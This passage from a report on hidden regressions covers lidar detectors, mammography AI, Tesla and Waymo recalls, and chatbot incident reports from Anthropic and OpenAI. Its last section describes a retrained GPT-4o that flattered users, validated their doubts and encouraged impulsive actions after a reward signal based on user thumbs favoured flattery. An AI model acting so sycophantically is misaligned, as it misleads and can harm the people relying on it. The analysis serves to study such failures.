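A tenth of the labelled data was enough to recover almost all of the average score. With automatic labels, the average fell by only 1.1 points while the pedestrian score fell by 6.4, because better scores for buses and trucks offset part of the loss. Tanaka and colleagues suspect that the labelling model struggled with small objects. This is close to a hidden regression after an input change, because the team retrained the detector after the lidars changed and the small drop in the average hid a larger one for pedestrians. However, the drops are measured against the old detector running on the new lidars, and neither version was a deployed product.

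The researchers also tried to improve the robotaxi's own detector by training it on data from both vehicles and then fine-tuning it on robotaxi data. Its average score rose from 58.6 to 64.7, with large gains for buses and bicycles, but its score fell from 67.6 to 65.0 for pedestrians and from 52.8 to 50.4 for trucks. The robotaxi's lidars stayed the same, so these two scores fell after retraining without any change of sensor. A company that trains one model for old and new hardware could face the same trade-off.

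Differences of two or three points could be due to chance, since Tanaka and colleagues don't report repeated runs. They compared eight versions of the jointly trained detector, seven of them fine-tuned in different ways, and all scored between 65.0 and 65.9 on pedestrians. This makes chance variation in the fine-tuning a less likely explanation, but all eight versions came from the same joint training run, so variation in that run could still matter. The published scores combine objects at all distances up to 120 metres, so they don't show whether the detector did worst on distant pedestrians.

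Most other lidar studies move a model between public datasets, which makes the cause of a drop in performance harder to identify. *GBlobs* (2025) attributes poor transfer partly to differences in beam count and vertical field of view. *CornerPoint3D* (2025) reports that the average size of objects also changes between datasets, which causes errors in a detector that estimates a car's full shape from the visible part. Labels differ too, so Rist and colleagues had to merge the categories of KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo's dataset into a common list to compare them.

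Their own method leaves the lidar input unchanged but trains the model to also predict which parts of the surrounding space are occupied, using information combined from many scans. This improved accuracy by 7 to 8 percentage points when they moved models between nuScenes and Waymo, but slightly reduced it for moves to or from KITTI. A method that helps with one change of lidar may therefore not help with another.

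Tanaka and colleagues avoid the differences in country and labelling, but not every difference in traffic. A bus may follow different roads from a taxi and meet more buses, which could explain some of the large change in the bus score. All these driving experiments replace sensors with others of the same kind, so they provide little evidence about the effects of removing a kind of sensor altogether, as Tesla did with radar.

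### Upgrades to mammography machines

Mammography machines from different makers process images differently. In the examples in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, Hologic's images emphasise sharp features the most and Siemens's the least. Processing can also change when a machine gets new software. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by de Vries and colleagues in which an upgrade changed the images in ways hardly visible to the human eye but greatly increased the number of women an AI flagged.

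That study took place in the Grampian region of Scotland, which used five Hologic machines of the same model. A commercial AI called Mia assessed 55,916 past screenings from 2016 to 2019, so its output did not affect anyone's care. Mia flagged 47.7% of the women at the manufacturer's preset threshold, while the screening service had recalled 5.0% for further tests.

The manufacturer then set a higher threshold using a sample of local images. This revealed that the share of women flagged had jumped suddenly on each of four machines, at different dates that matched each machine's software upgrade. Mia flagged between 8.3% and 13.2% of women in the months before the upgrade, and between 23.8% and 38.6% afterwards. Mia had not changed, and the first radiologist to read each image recalled about as many women as before.

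The machines were upgraded on different dates, and a change in the women attending is very unlikely to have coincided with the upgrade at each one, so this is strong evidence that the upgrade caused the jump. The study doesn't show which change to the images was responsible. Mackenzie and colleagues list several changes in the version they blame, including a higher X-ray dose for small breasts. But they give a different version number from the original study and describe a fourfold increase, where the original study found a threefold one, so their list may not apply to the same upgrade.

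The manufacturer responded by setting two thresholds on Mia's 0-to-1 scale, 0.2712 for images taken before the upgrade and 0.4319 for images taken after it. The researchers tested both on 45,444 screenings that had not been used to set them.

| | Women flagged | Cancers flagged, out of 303 found by screening |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mia, preset threshold | 48.3% | 298 |
| Mia, separate thresholds | 13.0% | 277 |
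| First radiologist | 5.4% | 261 |

The new thresholds removed 16,033 flags, including 21 for women with cancer. Those 21 are negative flips, and a report on the lower flagging rate alone would omit them. Most services would still accept the trade-off, because they cannot recall half of all the women screened. The images taken after the upgrade included so few cancers that the manufacturer needed 35 extra cases to set the second threshold. The model was not retrained, so this case shows only how an input change affects a fixed model.

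A fall in the number of women flagged is easier to overlook than a jump. In the Swiss study of three makes of machine, *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, a single threshold flagged 23.5% of mammograms from Siemens machines and only 5.0% of those from Philips machines. A clinic that replaced a Siemens machine with a Philips one might welcome the drop. But Philips machines took the images for only 33 of the 115 screen-detected cancers, and these included 12 of the 16 that the AI missed.

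With a separate threshold for each make, the AI still missed 8 of the 33 cancers on Philips images, and the number it missed on Siemens images rose from 2 to 4 out of 62. An executive at the AI's manufacturer told the researchers that most of its training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. If that explains the poor results on Philips images, the AI needs retraining more than a new threshold. The researchers chose the thresholds and measured their effect on the same mammograms, so results in practice could be worse. Different women attended each clinic, but adjusting for age, breast density and several other factors left a large gap between the makes. One clinic replaced its machine during the study, but the published results don't separate the mammograms taken before and after.

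Testing on past images may not reveal such problems in advance. Google's system, which needed a new threshold in its trial run, had done well on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. Factors other than the make of machine can also vary. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) examined seven factors, including machine version, X-ray exposure and how firmly the machine compresses the breast. AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads* reports that such settings affected radiologists as well as AI.

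Mackenzie and colleagues collected data on 498 British mammography machines and found up to seven software versions in use for a single machine model. Among the Siemens machines, the X-ray dose ranged from 80% to 150% of the standard setting. The audit did not test any AI, so it did not measure how much harm these differences do. The researchers suggest training AI on unprocessed images, which would change less from one software version to the next, but hospitals rarely store them. They also warn that hospitals can't always reverse an upgrade that makes the AI less effective.

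## Vehicle recalls and defect investigations

Companies that sell or run cars in the United States must report safety defects to the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, which publishes their reports along with summaries of its own investigations. These are among the few public documents in which a company names the software release that introduced a fault and gives the dates when it found and fixed the fault.

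### What the documents can prove

Manufacturers write their own recall reports, describing the defect, the vehicles affected, the sequence of events and the repair. A report is good evidence that a fault existed, since a company has little reason to report a fault that didn't exist, but it is weaker evidence of the cause. Waymo left the cause field on NHTSA's form empty in three reports from 2025 and 2026, although it explained one of the faults elsewhere on the form. Tesla's and Waymo's reports also don't describe training data or release tests, so readers often can't tell whether the company retrained a model or edited ordinary code.

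The "estimated percentage with defect" on the forms is 100%, which means every vehicle listed had the faulty software, though most may never have malfunctioned.

NHTSA's investigations start with a preliminary evaluation and can move on to an engineering analysis, which Transport Topics reported could give the agency a basis for seeking a recall. Its summaries draw on data from the manufacturer and complaints from owners. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tesla ‘phantom braking’ issue is focus of federal safety probe* notes that NHTSA doesn't verify the complaints. Their number also depends on how many owners know about a problem and report it. NHTSA can close an investigation without deciding whether a defect exists, so a closed investigation doesn't mean the vehicle has no defect.

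All these documents cover faults that reached the road. If a company's tests catch a regression before release, there is normally nothing to recall, so recall records can't show how often such tests succeed.

### Tesla removes the radar

When Tesla dropped radar from new Model 3 and Model Y cars in spring 2021, it limited some features and promised to start restoring them within weeks, Electrek reported at the time. Some limits lasted much longer. *After Model 3, Y Tesla Removes Radar From Model S, X* (Nedelea, 2022) reports that in February 2022 Tesla's website still listed a longer minimum following distance than for cars with radar, and an 80 mph limit on automatic steering, up from 75 mph at first. ArenaEV's *Tesla Vision update rolls out to older models, radar plans are binned* describes a later increase to 85 mph. ArenaEV and Electrek both give 75 mph as the limit before that increase,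 so it is unclear which cars had the 80 mph limit.

Tesla had begun with its two higher-volume models so that it could quickly analyse a large amount of real-world data, according to its website, as quoted by Nedelea. In other words, the company expected to keep learning about the new system after customers started using it.

Some cars that already had a radar stopped using it. IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* reports that version 9 of Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, released in July 2021, relied on cameras alone. FSD is driver-assistance software that can steer, accelerate and brake on ordinary streets while the driver supervises. Teslarati reproduced a message informing FSD Beta users that their cars now ran on cameras, with a top Autopilot speed of 80 mph and fewer following distances to choose from.

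The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which rates cars for US insurers, ran the first independent tests in June 2021, on a Model 3 without radar. The car got the top rating for avoiding another vehicle and the second-highest for avoiding a pedestrian, according to Consumer Reports' *Tesla Model 3 Regains CR Top Pick Status and IIHS Safety Award*. An earlier Model 3 with radar had the same ratings. By the end of the year, both models had the top rating in both tests, according to Tesla's *Model Y Awarded IIHS Top Safety Pick+* (2021).

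These results are good evidence that emergency braking had not become much worse in the situations tested. But the tests measure whether a car brakes for a real obstacle, so a car that often brakes when nothing is there could still get the top rating.

### How Tesla checked the camera-only system

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI work, explained the decision in June 2021 at a workshop of CVPR, a computer-vision conference. CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Andrej Karpathy Gives A Keynote At CVPO 2021 Workshop* quotes him as saying that vision had become about 100 times better than radar, so radar was starting to "contribute noise". When camera and radar readings conflict, the software has to choose which to use, and Tesla expected the cameras to be right more often.

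That argument is about the average case, but a sensor that is worse on average can still be right in the rare cases where the better one fails. Radar measures distance and speed directly, while a neural network has to infer them from images. Leaf Jiang, who runs a company that develops a different camera-based method, told IEEE Spectrum that such inference is less reliable in ambiguous scenes. His example was distinguishing an adult at 50 metres from a child at 25 metres.

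Tesla trained a new network for the camera-only system. According to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021), the training set contained a million ten-second videos with 6 billion labelled objects, including their distance and velocity. The labels came from neural networks too slow to run in a car, human reviewers, and recordings from radar, the sensor that the new model replaced. This is one of the few vehicle cases in which retraining after an input change is documented.

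Tesla then ran the new network in shadow mode in customers' cars and compared its output with the old network, the radar and the driver's behaviour. Ivanov, who watched the talk, reported about 1,000 years of driving in shadow mode. Engineers wrote more than 200 triggers, or rules that flag a moment for review. One looked for disagreement between camera and radar, and others picked out difficult situations such as entering a tunnel. The team corrected the errors it found, added data where necessary and retrained the network, over seven rounds. It also turned wrong predictions into automatic tests, according to Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21*, in effect building a regression suite from failures in the field.

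This process was thorough by the standards of what companies disclose, but it had limits. Karpathy said that a person had to think of triggers such as the one for tunnels. The team would find a rare situation that nobody had thought of only if it set off one of the general triggers. The comparison with radar also worked only in cars that still had radar.

Tesla's public results contain little information about regressions. Dynamically Typed reports, without giving figures, that the new system had higher precision and recall than the old one, meaning a larger share of the objects it detected were real and it missed fewer real ones. HackMD's *Tesla Vision*, unsigned notes on the talk, lists Karpathy's examples. The old system had slowed for bridges and lost track of a car that braked very hard. It detected a stationary object at 110 metres, while the new system began to slow at 180 metres.

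All of these are positive flips. McLellan (2021), in *Tesla Goes All-In on Vision...and Supercomputers*, remarks that Karpathy was never likely to show an example in which the radar did better. The notes also give a crash rate of one per 5 million miles for the old system and report no crashes for the new one. The new system had driven 15 million miles, but only 1.7 million of them on Autopilot, which is too few to compare crash rates.

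### Complaints about unexpected braking

In November 2021 a growing number of owners began to complain that their Teslas slowed suddenly on open roads with cruise control on, a fault widely known as phantom braking. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the closing summary of the investigation that followed, counts 99 complaints by the end of 2021 and 314 by 16 February 2022, when the agency opened the case. (The Philadelphia Inquirer reported 354 at the time.)

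A typical car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, with no vehicle ahead in its lane. Drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator. Many complaints described sunny weather and shadows on the road. This would fit the loss of the radar, since a shadow can look like an obstacle on camera but returns no radar echo. The Philadelphia Inquirer cites a Washington Post analysis in which about a third of the slowdowns happened on two-lane roads or highways, for example as a truck approached from the other direction. Slowdowns for oncoming trucks fit less well, because radar detects those trucks too.

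The complaint counts are poor evidence of when the fault began, because publicity clearly affected them. The table uses the newspaper's figures.

| Period | Complaints to NHTSA | Monthly rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| 22 months before November 2021 | 34 | 1.5 |
| Next three months | 107 | 36 |
| Two weeks after a Washington Post article in February 2022 | About 250 | About 540 |

Tesla removed the radar about six months before the first jump in complaints. That jump came days after Tesla recalled a version of FSD Beta for false emergency braking, and the larger jump followed the Post's article. The complaints were about slowdowns under cruise control, which NHTSA treats as separate from automatic emergency braking, but an owner who read about the recall would probably not have made that distinction.

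Publicity can prompt people to report a problem, but it doesn't explain why the problem occurred. One owner told the newspaper that his car had braked for no visible reason about eight times since June 2021, slowing from around 70 mph to 40. The number of cars without radar was also growing throughout this period, so complaints would probably have risen somewhat even without news coverage.

NHTSA also had Tesla's own complaint and field data, which should be less affected by news coverage. The agency found that some of the behaviour in those data "aligned with the transition" to cameras alone in mid-2021. This is the strongest evidence that the change made the cars worse, but only the timing matches. Tesla removed a sensor and introduced a new network at the same time, so the timing can't separate their effects, and NHTSA doesn't claim that either was the cause.

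The investigation covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years, and some of the 2021 cars had left the factory with radar. NECN reported that the IIHS award applied to every 2021 Model 3, with or without radar. It may have been possible to compare the rate of unexpected braking per mile in cars with and without radar, which would show much more than the number of complaints, but NHTSA's summary doesn't include those rates. The radar system also braked for no reason at bridges, so removing the radar may have stopped some false braking while causing more of it elsewhere.

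Over the whole investigation, NHTSA received 1,182 reports and Tesla received 25,731. Without duplicates, the total was 25,900, or about one for every 27 cars. NHTSA found no crashes or injuries. Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 to reduce the braking, and reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The updates may have caused the drop, but complaints also tend to decrease as news coverage declines, and the summary doesn't separate the two effects.

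NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency cited the low demonstrated hazard to drivers. The case involves an input change, a newly trained model and a fault that customers noticed after release, but it lacks proof that the version with radar would not have braked unexpectedly in the same places.

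### A warning system for cameras that can't see

Cameras work badly in glare, fog and dust. When Tesla began to remove radar, it developed software to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver, and sent the software to both new and existing cars. NHTSA began investigating this safeguard in October 2024, after four crashes of cars using FSD in poor visibility.

By March 2026 the agency had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD either failed to recognise that the cameras were impaired or warned the driver only immediately before impact (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). The agency found more crashes in similar conditions when it reviewed Tesla's responses. In those, FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

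Tesla began work on an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for some periods. Such gaps would also make it hard for a company to tell whether a new version had made such crashes more common.

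The nine crashes do not prove a regression. Radar might have tracked the vehicle ahead through fog or dust, but NHTSA did not compare these cars with similar ones that used radar, and a crash count is weak evidence of risk without the number of miles driven in poor visibility. The warning system was new, so it could not have lost an ability that an earlier version had. The evidence suggests that Tesla replaced a second sensor with a safeguard that did not always work.

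NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026, covering an estimated 3,203,754 cars. The agency is examining the original detector, the update and six more recent incidents. It does not appear to have published an outcome by early December 2026.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's school-bus recall is the best-documented case of a vehicle losing a behaviour it used to have. US drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, and wait until the lights are off and the arm is retracted. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus but drove on too early.

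NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation of the fault. Waymo's software already had a courtesy feature that kept the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the courtesy feature then moved the car. For example, the software might have predicted that the bus was about to pull out when children were still getting off.

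The courtesy feature existed before the August release, but Waymo states that the unwanted behaviour appeared only with that release. The problem was therefore a regression, not a longstanding gap in the system's abilities. It is also an example of entanglement, since a change to one component made an older one misbehave.

| Date | Days after 20 August | Event |
|---|---:|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | About 26 | Waymo deploys the release broadly |
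| 22 September | 33 | First known event |
| 25 September | 36 | First related traffic citation |
| October | 42–72 | Engineers find the cause while studying a rise in such events |
| 30 October | 71 | Waymo decides to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule |
| 5 November | 77 | First cars receive the fix |
| 14 November | 86 | Last of 12 related citations |
| 17 November | 89 | All affected cars have the fix |
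| 2 December | 104 | Waymo decides to conduct a recall |
| 10 December | 112 | Waymo files the recall report |

The 33 days before the first known event overstate how long the fault took to appear, because most of the fleet had received the release only about a week before that event. Recognising the pattern and fixing the fault took much longer. Field monitoring picked up the event of 22 September, but Waymo worked out only later that it was the first of a series.

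Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a media report about a Waymo car that had failed to stay stopped for a school bus in Atlanta, also on 22 September. This may have been the same event.

The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five of the 19 happened after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November saying software updates were in place. Waymo was still installing the fix until 17 November, so the cars involved may not have had it yet, and the five cases don't prove that it failed. The cars could also have passed the buses for some other reason, since the same update included further improvements to how they behaved around school buses. Either way,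 the letter made the problem sound closer to solved than it was.

Waymo's recall covered 3,067 vehicles. The company reported no collisions related to the fault, and argued that the lost behaviour was one of several protections because the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians as they passed a bus.

The report does not explain why tests before release missed the problem. They may have checked whether the car stopped but not how long it stayed stopped. The new version would have passed a test that ended once the car was stationary. It would also have passed a test of prediction accuracy if the new method was better on average.

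The filing gives no indication that Waymo changed the cars' sensors, and it doesn't specify whether the company trained a new prediction model or changed the method in some other way. The case is therefore a clear example of a hidden regression, but not of one that followed a change to the input pipeline. However, the predictions that the courtesy feature took as input had changed.

### Networks that ran irregularly or not at all

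A good network can fail if the surrounding software runs it at the wrong times. Tesla released FSD Beta 10.3 late on Saturday 23 October 2021, and by the next morning customers were reporting false collision warnings and sudden emergency braking.

Tesla described the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021). The car's computer has two chips, one of which could enter a low-power sleep state while the car was parked in certain modes. When the car woke up, the new release could break communication between the chips, and the video-processing networks on one of them then ran less regularly than they should have. This produced negative velocity estimates for other vehicles, presumably as if they were coming towards the car, and the car braked.

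The filing doesn't explain exactly how irregular running leads to a wrong velocity, but a simple calculation shows how it could. HackMD's notes give the cameras' rate as 36 images a second. Suppose a vehicle gets 0.1 metres closer between two images. If the software assumes that the images are 1/36 of a second apart, it calculates a closing speed of

0.1 m × 36 per second = 3.6 metres per second

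If a tenth of a second had really passed, the true speed would be only 1 metre per second. The weights could be the same in both cases, and a test that fed the network recorded video at a steady rate would not reveal the fault.

Within hours, Tesla stopped the update on cars that had not yet installed it. On the others, it restored an older version, switched off collision warnings and emergency braking, or did both. Switching off these features stopped the false braking but left some drivers without those safeguards for a time. Engineers reproduced the fault and found its cause by Sunday evening, and Tesla began sending out a corrected version on Monday morning. The recall covered 11,728 cars. Tesla had received 39 customer reports and knew of no crashes or injuries.

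Tesla took less than two days to begin fixing this fault, while Waymo took more than six weeks after its first known school-bus event. The difference is probably due largely to how easy the faults were to notice. False braking came with a chime and a message to the driver. A driverless taxi that moves off too early gives no alarm, and the fault appears only when the taxi meets a stopped school bus.

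Tesla's own tests had caught a different regression in the same release. On the Saturday, when the release was already a day late, chief executive Elon Musk wrote that internal testing had found a problem with some left turns at traffic lights, as Teixeira and Jin reported for Reuters. After Tesla withdrew the release, he wrote that no internal testing could cover every hardware configuration in all conditions. The sleeping chip is an example, since the fault depended on what the car had been doing while parked. Tesla kept the number of affected cars small by releasing first to a limited group of users. After an earlier update, in 2018, some owners lost automatic emergency braking for more than a day, according to Consumer Reports.

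In a later case, a network meant to detect blocked cameras didn't run at all on some of them. On cars with Tesla's newer Full Self-Driving (FSD) Computer 4.0, the software scheduled the network to run on the cameras in the pillars beside the doors only if the driver had turned FSD on. Drivers who used only the simpler automatic steering therefore got no warning if one of those cameras was blocked, and the car could still change lanes. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Software to Enable B-Pillar Blindness Detection* lists the affected software as versions 2023.32.4 to 2024.26.7, the last of which contains the fix.

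The recalled cars breached United Nations vehicle rules, which require both a warning and a block on lane changes. Tesla did not consider the risk unreasonable if only a pillar camera was blocked, because its cameras' fields of view overlap and the cars could still detect when other cameras were blocked. That may be true of most lane changes, but Tesla's page includes no test results to support it. The page also doesn't show whether cars with the newer computer ever had the missing check, so the fault may be an omission on new hardware rather than a regression. In either case, a test of the network's accuracy would have missed it.

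### Floods and construction zones

Two of Waymo's recalls from 2026 look more like cases where the cars never had an ability than cases where they lost one. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, detected the water, slowed down and drove on. That same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive. It later recalled 3,791 vehicles.

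In May, Waymo filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) because its cars did not reliably stop for flooded lanes on faster roads. It was still working on a permanent fix. The recall covers software going back to March 2022, and Waymo did not single out a release as the start of the problem. The recall also covers both the fifth and sixth generations of the system, which have different sensors, so new sensors are unlikely to have caused the problem. Most likely, the cars had never stopped reliably in these conditions.

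The construction-zone recall is harder to classify. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned freeway construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes such events to cars failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

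This recall of 3,871 vehicles also reaches back to March 2022, which again suggests that the software never had the ability it needed. But all the events that Waymo dates happened within about five weeks. A new release could cause such a cluster, as could more freeway driving or more roadworks, and the filing has no figures for either of those. The start date also doesn't prove that cars were making the same mistake in March 2022, because Waymo defined the recall by which vehicles could drive on freeways without a driver. To settle the question, someone would have to run an older version of the software on recordings of the same construction zones.

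Waymo restricted freeway driving while it looked for the causes. It updated the cars between 16 and 29 June. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards and slows the car when it may be in one.

### Comparing the cases

The table sorts the cases by how fully the evidence documents a hidden regression after an input change. Only the radar removal combined new inputs with documented retraining, but it is uncertain whether performance got worse. Waymo's school-bus case shows the clearest loss of a driving behaviour, but the vehicles' sensors stayed the same.

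| Case | Input changed? | Model retrained? | Loss shown? | Who noticed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla features limited after radar removal, 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes, but announced in advance | Tesla, before delivery |
| Tesla unexpected braking | Yes, radar removed | Yes | Possible; timing fits, cause not established | Owners |
| Tesla crashes in poor visibility | Yes, radar removed | Yes, for the camera system; unknown for the detector | No comparison with radar | NHTSA, from crash reports |
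| Waymo school buses | No sensor change reported; predictions changed | Not stated | Yes, from a named release | Waymo's monitoring, the media, police and a school district |
| Tesla FSD Beta 10.3 | Timing of video processing changed | Not stated | Yes, from a named release | Customers, by the next morning |
| Tesla pillar cameras | Newer computer | Not stated | Check missing; earlier presence not shown | Not stated |
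| Waymo floods | None reported | Not stated | Probably a missing ability | Waymo, after one event |
| Waymo construction zones | None reported | Not stated | Unclear; may be a missing ability | Waymo, after repeated events |

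## Incident reports and interviews from teams that run deployed models

Chatbot developers sometimes publish accounts of updates that went wrong. Two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI describe testing in more detail than the vehicle recall filings do, including which checks the company ran and why they missed the fault. The three accounts cover seven changes, only one of which was a retraining. The companies chose what to publish, so these incidents are not a representative sample.

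### Three faults in running Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains why Claude's answers got worse for some users in August and early September 2025. The causes were three faults in the software and servers that run the models, which Anthropic had not retrained.

| Fault | Began | Models | What users saw | Fixed or withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Worse answers | From 4 September |
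| Wrong settings on servers with Google's TPU chips | 25 August | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code | 2 September |
| Faulty selection of the next token | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly some Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Worse answers | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) |

The routing fault at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, engineers made a routine load balancing change that unintentionally sent more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted.

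A small share of requests can affect a large share of users. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. If each request had been routed independently, even the original rate of 0.8% would have given someone who sent 45 requests a 30% chance of this (1 − 0.992⁴⁵). But follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got many bad answers and others got none.

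In its first weeks, the fault would barely have changed an average score. If misrouted requests failed 10 percentage points more often than others, the overall failure rate would have risen by 0.08 points when 0.8% of requests were misrouted, and by 1.6 points when 16% were.

The token-selection fault had a longer history. In December 2024, engineers found that the software occasionally dropped the most probable next token, and they added a workaround. The token was dropped because some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers. For example, probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4010 differ in 32 bits but both round to about 0.4004 in the 16-bit format, so two steps can rank the same tokens differently.

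In August 2025 the engineers corrected this mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a second fault, in a shortcut that finds the most probable tokens approximately. For some models and batch sizes (a batch is the group of requests a server processes together), the shortcut returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the fault could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, which was slightly less efficient.

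Before releasing such changes, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety tests, has engineers try the model, and starts with a small group of users. These checks missed all three faults, which Anthropic says is partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A programming agent that makes a syntax error, runs the code and corrects it will still pass a test that scores only the finished program.

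Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic didn't investigate until late in the month because the complaints looked like normal variation in feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's server change. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters, developed evaluations that better separate working from broken software, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the live systems. Of these, only the tests on live systems are likely to catch a routing fault, because the model itself was fine.

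### Three changes to Claude Code

The second report, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, covers March and April 2026. Again, none of the changes involved retraining the model, but two altered the text it received and so were changes to the input pipeline.

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | What users noticed | Tests before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Claude seemed less intelligent | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits |
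| Old reasoning deleted after a long pause | 26 March | 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool | No fault found |
| Instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | Worse coding | No decline found |

Anthropic deliberately lowered the effort setting because, at high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. The company knew that results would get slightly worse and explained the change in a message inside the product, so this loss wasn't hidden. Most users left the setting at medium even after the company made it easier to find, but enough users complained that Anthropic raised it again.

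The second change was meant to save money. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the reasons for its previous edits are available on each turn. When a user returned after more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete the older reasoning once, but a bug made it do so on every turn for the rest of the session. The conversation still recorded the model's file changes but increasingly lacked the reasons for them.

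This bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, a condition few tests are likely to imitate. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One of them changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic believes the bug also led to separate complaints about usage limits running out too fast, because each deletion forced the system to process stored text again.

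Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 didn't. The test covered only one bug, which Anthropic already knew about, so it is weak evidence of how often a better reviewer would prevent such incidents.

The third change added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before a user's message. The line set Claude a limit of 25 words between tool uses and, in most cases, 100 words in its final answer. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression. After users complained, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure each line's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

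That comparison is better evidence of cause than most incident reports contain, because the engineers changed one line and kept the same model. The drop also appeared in two models with different tokenizers, so the new tokenizer can't explain it. The figure may overstate the damage, though. Anthropic ran several evaluations but reports only one result, without a margin of error, and the most striking of several noisy results tends to exaggerate the true effect.

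Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. It also promised to gradually release changes that might make the model less capable, and said more of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code instead of an internal one.

### A retrained model that flattered its users

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 involved retraining. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

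OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each update, it trains the model on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The rating combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

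A calculation with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose the final rating is a weighted average of the main signal, which favours an honest answer, and the thumbs signal, which favours a flattering one.

| | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Rating with weights of 80% and 20% | Rating with weights of 60% and 40% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Honest answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

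Switching from the first set of weights to the second makes training favour flattery instead of honesty, although neither signal's score for either answer has changed.

The update also changed how the model used fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the problem when they were combined. Testing the changes one by one would therefore not have been enough here, although it worked well for Claude Code's prompt.

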